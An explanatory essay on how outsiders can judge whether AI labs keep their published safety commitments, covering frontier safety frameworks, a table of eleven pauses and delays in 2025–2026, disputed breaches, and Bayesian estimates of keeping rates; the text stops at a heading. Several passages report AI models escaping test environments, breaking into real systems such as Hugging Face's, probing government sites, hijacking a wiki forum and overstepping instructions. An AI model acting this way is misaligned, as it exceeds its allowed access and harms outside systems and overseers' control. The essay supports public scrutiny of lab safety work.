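# Judging how reliable an AI lab's safety commitment is from the few times it has been tested in public

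## What an outsider is trying to estimate

The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, publish safety commitments. A commitment is a lab's public statement that it will take a stated safety action, such as holding back a release or stopping training until its safeguards improve, if a stated condition arises. These conditions have seldom arisen so far, and when one does, outsiders usually hear of it from the lab. They therefore have to judge how far to trust a commitment from a short record that the lab itself has largely written.

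On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader with the username Archimedes asked whether there was any way to know that the delay was more than show. It applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Archimedes suggested that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

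A real pause and a gap in the normal cycle look much the same from outside, because labs do not publish their training schedules. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the public's knowledge of the technology and its risks comes mainly from the companies.

### If-then commitments and who controls them

Anthropic describes its original safety policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the lab puts certain safeguards in place. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that links the capabilities to the safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. When it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it found twelve companies with such a framework. Eight gave conditions for halting a model's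 development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the framework.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a plainer if-then form. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

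The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two columns beside each capability threshold, one for the company's own plans and one for what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Many of the company's own plans come from a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, however, that the company has also said that missing these goals would "reflect poorly". An outsider therefore has to work out which statements are promises before asking whether Anthropic keeps them.

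Labs write their own safety commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still chooses most of what goes in. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses the law's specific thresholds in a separate document.

The labs also decide when the condition has arisen. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that it is. At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders have a little more influence at Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, can ask for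 an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. The reviewer can disagree in public, but the company still decides whether the threshold has been met.

Finally, the labs can change the text. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026. When it published the first version, it stated that changes would need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. This restrains management somewhat, but the board and the Trust are both part of Anthropic's own structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to two of the thresholds since the previous report.

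OpenAI can relax its safeguards without breaking its safety commitment or issuing a new version of it. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

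### Triggers, keeps and breaches

A commitment's trigger is the condition under which it requires action. Once the trigger has occurred, the lab either does what it promised (a keep) or does not (a breach).

Anthropic's log contains a small example of both a keep and a breach. When the company launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It kept this promise in February 2026 with a report for Claude Opus 4.6. The breach concerns the first version of the policy, which called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was minor, but it fits the definition of a breach, and outsiders know of it because Anthropic looked for shortfalls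 and reported them.

An invocation is an occasion on which a lab takes a safety action and presents it as what its commitment or safety standard required. Invocations may not be keeps, though they make the news and are easy to count that way. The November delay was an invocation, since Amodei explained it by a higher standard that Anthropic had recently decided to require for its next generation of models. But the passage announcing it, which StanislavKrym quotes, mentions no published threshold that called for a delay, and Anthropic had said explicitly in April 2026 that it remains free to pause even where its policy does not require it. A voluntary pause may tell an outsider something good about the lab, but it is weaker evidence of what the lab does when a promise binds it.

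A member of the public who is counting on the commitment cares about its reliability, which is the probability that the lab does what it promised if the dangerous condition that triggers the commitment arises. Reliability allows for the chance that the lab changes the promise first or fails to recognise the trigger. Most of the visible evidence concerns the keeping rate, which is the probability that the lab keeps the commitment, given that the commitment still stands and the lab has recognised the trigger.

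### How the two are related

For a promise to do its work, it must still be in force when the danger comes, the lab must see that the condition has arisen, and then the lab must act. The probability that all of this happens is a product:

**reliability = P(promise still stands) × P(trigger recognised, given that it stands) × P(kept, given both)**

The last term is the keeping rate. The identity is the chain rule for the probability that several events all happen. The events need not be independent, because each term is conditional on the earlier ones. The identity leaves out a lab that drops its promise but acts safely anyway, so it measures how far one can rely on the promise. The chance of safe behaviour may be somewhat higher.

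Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promise has a 70% chance of surviving until the danger arises, that the lab then has an 80% chance of recognising the trigger, and that it has a 90% chance of keeping the promise once it does. Reliability is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. If the lab always kept its promise after recognising the trigger, reliability would rise only to 56%.

An outsider can't assume that the chance of the promise still standing is close to 1. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. By August 2026, a model called Astra was nearing that level in cybersecurity and OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.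 A rewrite can make a promise stricter or looser, so the timing alone doesn't count against OpenAI. But a reader who relied on the 2025 wording was relying on a text that OpenAI already expected to update.

Whether a lab will recognise that it has crossed a threshold can be just as uncertain. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for two years' worth of AI progress to happen in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) followed the company's statements about this through the second half of the year. In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July,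 though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It also acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to prove that anyone missed a trigger. But the episode shows that competent people with the same data can disagree about whether a trigger has occurred, and that the public learns the answer late. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an outsider who did not read amended prospectuses could easily have missed it.

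Visible invocations bear directly only on the keeping rate, because a lab can invoke a commitment only if the commitment still exists and the lab has decided that it applies. If the lab has deleted the promise, or nobody there has noticed the dangerous capability, outsiders see no invocation, so a long list of invocations is compatible with any number of lapsed promises or unnoticed triggers. Evidence on those has to come from elsewhere, such as logs of policy changes and outside evaluators with access to internal data. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of such access in the autumn of 2026, but METR was there at Anthropic's invitation.

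### How a piece of evidence changes an estimate

Working out how much an invocation should change anyone's mind takes one piece of mathematics, Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds. Odds compare two hypotheses. If the odds are 1 to 3, the first hypothesis is a third as probable as the second, which makes the probabilities 25% and 75% if there are no others. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The rule is:

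**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

An outsider may be unsure whether a lab's commitment is robust, meaning that the lab would keep it even when doing so seriously harms its interests, or opportunistic, meaning that the lab keeps it only while doing so does little harm or brings a benefit. Suppose the outsider starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the commitment is robust, a probability of 25%. The lab then holds back a finished model for two months, as it had promised. The outsider estimates that a lab with a robust commitment would do this eight times in ten, and a lab with an opportunistic one four times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 8/4, or 2, so the new odds are 2 to 3. The probability that the commitment is robust has risen to 40%, but the outsider should still think it is more likely to be opportunistic.

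If the model was not ready for release anyway, the lab gave up nothing by delaying it, and an opportunistic lab would also have announced the delay eight times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 3. Archimedes was worried about this problem. If a lab would make the same announcement whether or not it was giving anything up, the announcement is no evidence that it was, however well it fits a flattering story about the lab.

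With several cases, an outsider multiplies the ratios, provided that each case adds independent evidence (three press statements about one decision count as one case). Figures such as the eight in ten and the four in ten are judgements, and most disagreement about a particular case will be about them.

### Adequacy and sincerity

A promise can be reliable without being adequate, meaning strong enough to make anyone safe. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For these systems, Anthropic plans to publish reports describing its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, which is that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will *not* carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects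 to meet that standard too, but doesn't guarantee it. It could always keep its promise to publish, whatever level of risk it had to report. A lab can always make itself more reliable by promising less, so comparing two labs, or two versions of one policy, is not very informative unless the promises are similarly strong.

Sincerity is about what the lab's leaders want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely, "we would stop", and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Even if he means every word, the company could fail to recognise when it should stop, or its leaders may break the promise because they sincerely believe that carrying on is safer. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, gives an illustration in which things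 have about an 80% chance of going well if your own lab moves fast and only 60% if anyone else does, so stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not binding itself to its industry-wide recommendations, which is that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

Leaders with little concern for safety may also keep a promise, because breaking it would hurt them too much. A commenter, Afterimage, trusted the November delay partly for this reason, arguing that faking a pause now would throw away people's trust in Anthropic for very minor gains. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

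## Listing every occasion on which the promise was tested

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least six pauses, delays or slowdowns on safety grounds. Most of these did not test a promise, because the lab had made none that called for what it did. To find the cases that did, an outsider has to start with the promise and then look for occasions when it applied.

### Promise first, then triggers, then outcomes

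The list starts with the exact wording in force on the day of each test. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics of the revision highlighted the removal of persuasion from the dangers it addresses, so an outsider working from the 2023 text would be watching for a trigger that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents, and any list of OpenAI's promises after that date needs both documents. Sometimes a gap of about a week matters. Anthropic first switched on its stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025, eight days after rewriting their security requirements so that they no longer had to stop the most sophisticated insiders.

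The next step is to separate promises from plans. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks labs' safety practices, keeps a page of their commitments, which is a good place to start. It urges labs to distinguish promises from plans, but they often don't. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.) OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so continuing a run the next day without the documents would have been embarrassing but not a breach.

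Anthropic's newest rule is easier to list. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic calls the rule experimental, but it specifies when it applies, what the company will do and for how long. An outsider can therefore list it now and leave the outcome blank, although only Anthropic will know when training ended and when the research use began.

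The triggers should go on the list before anyone looks at outcomes. Labs announce pauses but seldom announce that they carried on, so a search that starts from pauses will find almost nothing except good behaviour. For example, the news story *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) mentions that Meta had disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. But *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was only the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI. A list of pauses would therefore leave out Meta. Whether Meta was obliged to pause depends on its own framework, which an outsider would only think to check after listing the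 incident.

For each case, the outsider then records the trigger, the action, its scope and length, when it happened, when the lab disclosed it, and who has confirmed it. Finally, the outsider classifies the case. It has a written trigger if a text already in force named both the condition and the response. It is an incident case if something went wrong and the lab reacted without a text prescribing the reaction. Otherwise it is discretionary.

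### Eleven cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case | Trigger | What the lab did | When it happened | When disclosed | Known from | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold | Launched the model with stronger filters and security | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Anthropic | Written trigger |
| OpenAI: open-weight model | Wanted more safety tests | Delayed the release | July to 5 August 2025 | 11 July 2025 | OpenAI | Discretionary |
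| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws | Gave it only to selected partners | April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Discretionary |
| OpenAI: long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Paused staff access and rebuilt the safeguards | Ended several weeks before disclosure | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI | Incident |
| OpenAI: runs with code or internet tools | Hugging Face breach | Paused these runs, then restored them one by one | From July 2026 | Details on 18 August | OpenAI | Incident |
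| OpenAI: Astra | Could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | From 7 August 2026 | Same day | OpenAI; a White House official on the delayed release | Written trigger |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Paused it for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment | Dates not given | 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Incident |
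| Anthropic: tests and reinforcement learning | Models reached real systems during tests | Paused some cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, up to late August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | Anthropic; METR to investigate the incidents | Incident |
| OpenAI: frontier training | A research model got onto the internet | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Start on 25 September, end on 23 October | OpenAI | Incident |
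| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short of the company's safety bar | Held back the release | Release planned for October 2026 | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | Discretionary |
| Anthropic: next model | A new, higher internal standard | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | November 2026 to January 2027 | 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Discretionary |

The ASL-3 case is the plainest test in the table, and it involved no pause. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was a set of protections against stealing a model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it launched the model with the protections on and said it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic had set out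 both the condition and the response in writing beforehand, and it acted accordingly.

OpenAI's finding about Astra is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said the framework required the slowdown, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. But the written halt applies to a model that reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September.

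OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. This partial pause may still have been what the framework called for, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. If OpenAI had specified them by early August, it was free to continue under them, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it had. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The case belongs under written triggers, since OpenAI presented its steps as a response under the framework, but it counts as a kept promise only on a fairly generous reading.

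OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run also stayed on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the Astra finding caused the pause, the pause had a written trigger too.

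The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI's conclusion about Astra prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the two weeks in the past tense on 18 August. If they were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, before the company had reached that conclusion. The timing suggests that the breach prompted the pause, although Fortune reported that OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Someone could reasonably classify the pause differently, and the table would then have three written triggers instead of two.

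Anthropic's August pauses also followed incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that some of its models had gained access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that it paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and that some were still paused when it wrote the post. Gizmodo dates the post to a Monday, which was 31 August.

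Twelve days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that Anthropic took a different position, saying its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause was probably under way at the time, since it lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August. A list with only one date per case would not show this overlap.

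The September pause shows how far the date of an event can be from the date of its announcement. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and gave a different cause, a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* and press coverage such as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Dating the pause by the announcements would make it four weeks long, rather than the eleven days OpenAI later reported.

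OpenAI also made a small new promise during that pause, to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did add safeguards, including a ban on internet access during frontier training. But the condition was OpenAI's own confidence, so almost any resumption would have satisfied it.

The discretionary cases, in which no published threshold required the lab to hold back a model, otherwise have little in common. In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed the company's open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) to allow more safety tests. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic kept that model from the public in April 2026 amid concerns about its hacking ability. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy at the time concerned weapons, sabotage and automated research. Beaumont (2026),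 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest discretionary case. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one, and its main purposes are to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model). Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary. The delay is due to run into January 2027, so its length is still a forecast.

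Almost everything in the table comes from the lab concerned, though outsiders have examined some of the incidents. Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, and Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and staff, with an option to extend. Those inquiries examined what the models had done and why, but did not establish how much training stopped or for how long. The only outside statement about Astra comes from a White House official, who told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. This confirms that OpenAI told the government the same thing it told the public, but the official was not describing an inspection.

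### How the count depends on the rule

The eleven cases shrink quickly once an outsider asks for something more specific than a safety measure.

| Rule for counting | Cases |
|---|---|
| Every safety measure in the table | 11 |
| The same, with OpenAI's Hugging Face, Astra and reinforcement learning measures treated as one episode | 9 |
| Only cases in which some model training stopped or started late | 5 |
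| Only cases in which a lab stopped training all its most capable models | 1 |
| Only cases with a written trigger | 2 |
| Only written triggers that called for stopping work | 1 |

The right rule depends on the question. The first is reasonable for asking whether the labs ever slow down for safety, which they do. Only the last two rows are relevant to whether a lab does what it promised in advance, and they combine two companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one case with a written trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, so neither its August pauses nor its November delay could test that pledge.

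Reviewers should decide what counts as one case before they start counting, and apply the same rule to every lab. OpenAI has seven entries in the table and Anthropic has four. That could mean that OpenAI is more willing to stop, that it has had more accidents, or that it describes as several measures what another lab would describe as one. The last possibility matters because counting the three measures from OpenAI's summer episode as one case cuts its lead from three cases to one.

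Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The ad hoc decisions have another drawback for outsiders, because nobody could have said beforehand what would count as keeping the promise.

### Mistakes that inflate the list

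Press reports make it easy to count one episode twice. Condon called the September pause the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted development, and dated the first to July. Fortune described the pause announced on 18 August as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. A list built from both stories would have separate halts in July, August and September. In its post, OpenAI treats the July and August measures as parts of one effort, in which it stopped certain runs after the breach and then paused reinforcement learning.

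Fortune's use of "first" is also doubtful. OpenAI had already disclosed, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), that it had paused internal access to a model built to work for long periods, after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. IT Brief New Zealand reported that limited use had resumed several weeks before that disclosure. This was an earlier pause in development only if letting staff use an unreleased model counts as development.

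Secondhand accounts also tend to overstate partial pauses. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic had described pausing the higher-risk environments. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was pausing development of Astra, but OpenAI had paused the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls. Readers can catch such errors by checking what the lab said it paused in its own post. In these cases it was a category of runs, a set of environments or a group of workloads. Even the September pause, which came closest to a general halt, was limited to the most capable models.

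Some stops have nothing to do with a safety promise. In September 2026 OpenAI froze new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui's article grouped this with talk of a voluntary safety slowdown and called the two a "double-pause". In June 2026 Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched only days earlier. Quartz covered the episode. Anthropic was following a US government directive, so the shutdown is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise.

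Delays for weak performance also don't count as safety delays. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had put off its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice, and only the second delay, in July 2025, was for safety tests. Altman had cited an unexpected research advance for the first, in June.

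It is harder to say whether GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a test of the promise. Jain explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that oversteps its instructions is both a safety problem and a worse product, so a company with no interest in safety might also have held it back. The case can stay on the list as long as the entry records both the safety motive and the commercial one.

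### Apparent breaches and the companies' replies

Labs publicise their own pauses, so a search of their newsrooms will find more kept promises than broken ones. To find breaches, an outsider has to consult watchdog groups, legislators and reporters. For each accusation, as for each pause, the outsider has to establish which version of the commitment was in force, what it required, and what the company did.

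The most direct accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or hiding abilities, for a model at that level, and that OpenAI had launched without them. It argued that this also broke California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

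The Codex case is a disputed breach of a promise written in advance, which makes it more informative than most of the pauses. OpenAI's defence depends on a generous reading of the framework, and so does the view that pausing only part of the work on Astra kept the promise. An outsider therefore has to read the framework the same way in both cases, and could count both against the company on a strict reading or both in its favour on a lenient one.

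Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's testing and safety, about three weeks later. It said that the March version was an experimental release and that documentation would follow. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where labs promised governments to be open about their safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks. Most people would consider the model card late for a model anyone could use. But the Seoul text set no deadline in days, so the strength of the case against Google depends on whether "experimental" fairly describes a public release.

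Promises with deadlines are easier to judge. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would produce a revised version within three months. This was a small promise, but xAI missed the May deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the revised framework in August. xAI also launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 but did not publish the model card until August. The closest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, who said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That answers the concern that nobody had tested the model, but it doesn't address the missed deadline.

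One accusation from 2026 does not involve a clear promise. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic did not give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute before its release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper called it the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Withholding the model departed from custom and may matter a good deal for safety, but it would be a breach only if Anthropic had promised the institute access.

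TechRadar accused OpenAI of hiding for weeks that one of its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting this sort of misalignment, and that it would change its approach. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. The case should stay on the list as unresolved, with the accusation and the reply side by side, until someone checks whether the hijacking met the framework's definition of such an incident and happened after the framework took effect.

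## How much a handful of kept promises can show

Suppose a lab's promise has been tested four times and the lab has kept it every time. That is a better record than Anthropic or OpenAI has, with one written trigger each. Suppose also that outsiders saw every case and that the promise was about equally hard to keep each time. Neither of these last two assumptions is realistic, but they let us work out what a record of four out of four implies about how often the lab keeps its promise.

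The crudest estimate is four divided by four, or 100%. The textbook margin of error doesn't help, because its formula multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, so a perfect record gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out the same fault in error bars for tests of AI models, since a model can easily get every question right on a small test. The formula can also mislead on larger samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that when the true rate is 50%, the formula's 95% intervals contain it 95.3% of the time with 17 trials but only 91.9% of the time with 40.

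### Laplace's rule of succession

Bayes' rule avoids the problem by starting from what the outsider believed before seeing any cases. This belief, called a prior, spreads probability over all possible keeping rates from 0 to 1. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally probable.

If the lab keeps its promise with probability p each time, independently, the chance that it does so four times in a row is p⁴. The outsider updates the uniform prior by multiplying it by p⁴ and rescaling so that the total probability is 1. The resulting density is 5p⁴, which rises steeply towards p = 1. Its mean, 5/6 or about 0.83, is also the probability that the lab will keep the promise next time. The probability that p is below any value x is x⁵, so there is a 5% chance that p is below 0.55.

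This curve is a beta distribution, and beta distributions make the updating very easy. An outsider who starts with the prior Beta(a, b) and then sees some keeps and breaches ends up with

**Beta(a + keeps, b + breaches), whose mean is (a + keeps) / (a + b + cases)**

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the mean estimate of the rate at which a lab keeps its promises is (keeps + 1) / (cases + 2). This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and it amounts to adding one imaginary keep and one imaginary breach to the record. After a single real keep, the mean is 2/3 and there is a 5% chance that the rate is below 0.22, so the one written-trigger case at each lab is weak evidence by itself.

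### Why other methods give different answers

| Method | Imaginary cases added to the record | Mean after four keeps | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1 keep, 1 breach | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Jeffreys prior | ½ keep, ½ breach | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Exact limit | 0 keeps, 1 breach | (gives only a limit) | 0.47 |

The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, with extra probability near 0 and near 1. Four kept promises almost eliminate the probability near 0 but leave the probability near 1, so the estimate is higher than with a uniform prior.

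The exact limit uses no prior. It is the lowest rate at which four keeps in a row would still have a 5% chance of happening, which is the fourth root of 0.05, or 0.47. Someone who always calculated limits this way would set them too high at most 5% of the time, but that is not the same as a 95% probability that this lab's rate is above 0.47. The formula from Brown and colleagues shows that the exact limit is also the 5% point of Beta(4, 1), the distribution an outsider with a uniform prior would have after only three keeps. In effect, the method adds an imaginary breach and no imaginary keep, which is why its limit is the lowest in the table.

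Brown and colleagues call the exact method "wastefully conservative". For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the statistician Edwin Wilson's, which gives a lower limit of about 0.60 here. They base these recommendations on how often each interval contains the true value over many repetitions, so an outsider can't use them to decide what to believe about a particular lab before seeing its record.

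### Choosing a prior

The choice between these priors matters a lot with only four cases and no breaches, though it would hardly matter with a few hundred cases. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) studied records in which the event of interest had never happened. They found that priors meant to express ignorance gave very different answers, and concluded that none of them could count as objective. They recommend a prior based on what one knows.

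Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. A standard calculation from those 167 patients alone gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 5% chance that the new agent was more than five times as dangerous, and got an upper limit of 0.11%.

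For AI labs, the best available starting point is the rate at which companies and governments have kept other kinds of promises. Suppose a sceptic expects a lab to keep about 60% of its promises, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from five earlier cases. That gives a Beta(3, 2) prior. An optimist expects 90%, as if from ten earlier cases, which gives a Beta(9, 1) prior. After the lab keeps four promises out of four, the sceptic's estimate is 0.78 and the optimist's is 0.93. The record has halved the gap between them, and the remaining gap comes from their priors. Anyone publishing an estimate should therefore state the prior, and preferably show the result under a second one.

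Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, then remarked that the figure would be far higher for someone who understood why the sun rises. Similarly, a count of kept promises leaves out other things an outsider might know, such as who can overrule a lab's safety staff.

### The rule of three and why it fails here

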